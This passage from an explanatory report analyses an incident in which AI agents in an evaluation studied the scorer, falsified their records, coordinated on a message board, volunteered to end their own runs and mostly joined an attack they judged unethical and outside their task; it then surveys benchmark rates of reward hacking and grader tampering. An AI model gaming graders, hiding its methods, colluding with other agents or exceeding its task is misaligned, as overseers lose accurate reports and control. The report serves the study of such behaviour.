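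One would expect this behaviour from instrumental convergence, but much of it also came from the agents' mistaken belief that someone would check how they obtained the flags. Without that belief, they would have had no reason to study the scorer or falsify their records. The rumour about strict marking, which a designer might expect to deter cheating, led them to spend several days on this extra work.

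Survival is the exception, since agents repeatedly risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only other agents. Some agents recruited volunteers for these experiments, looking for agents with little working time left. They had most success with agents that had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent still had a very large budget but gave in to pressure from the others, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero".

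Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as an agent that cares only about the reward for its current actions. The volunteers don't fit this description. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of passing, and it can try an experiment that would end its run but has a 10 per cent chance of getting 300 other agents a pass. The experiment would lower the agent's own expected passes by 0.02 and raise the group's total by about 30. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to try it. Believing that its own chances were near zero explains why an agent had little to lose by volunteering, but not why it volunteered.

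One agent that had proposed such experiments cancelled its own after estimating that the benefit was below 5 per cent and the risk to its task perhaps above 20 per cent. At least one other agent declined to join the attack because it judged it malicious. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon took part, although they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical.

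Their training probably explains this. OpenAI trains its models to work with copies of themselves through an official tool, and it found that some agents had also learned during training to use improvised channels. The agents may therefore have helped each other out of habit, or taken messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent had to recreate software that it could only test from outside. It got access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. Attempts to explore forbidden parts of the system became more common over at least one of the training runs behind the research model.

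ExploitGym was an evaluation, not a training run, so a pass would presumably not have changed the agents' networks. The agents were pursuing a score that brought them no reward in the technical sense. This is some evidence that training had given them an aim, or at least a very persistent habit, of getting graders to pass their work. In November 2026, Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Greenblatt argued on Redwood Research's blog that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack rewards because doing so raises their score.

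Unlike Cohen's agent, these agents showed no sign of trying to guard a reward for years. A pass on a test is a single result, and an agent can do nothing more to protect it once its run ends. The incident supports the prediction that pursuing a score leads a machine to seek resources and hide what it is doing, but it provides little evidence of what a machine would do if its rewards kept arriving.

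### How often models cheat

The agents in the incident worked under unusual conditions. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Impossible tasks and very long working times also made cheating more likely than in most uses.

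*OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on long engineering tasks, found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 per cent, across 14 models. Model reviewers read every trial, and the researchers checked each case by hand. Google's Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3 per cent, although it ranked in the middle for ability. Eight of the 38 attempts earned some credit, which the researchers then removed. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the code. The low success rate therefore reflects the test's design as much as the models' intentions.

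Gray Swan, an AI security company, found much larger differences between models. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker compares systems on 17 criteria, and in late 2026 Fakti.bg reported the results for reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent across 25 test scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

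These rates depend on how easy the scenarios make it to cheat, so they can't be compared with the rates from *OWE-Bench* as measures of the same tendency. They also don't measure reward tampering. Gemini 3.8 Flash could have reached 62.8 per cent without ever trying to change how its score was calculated.
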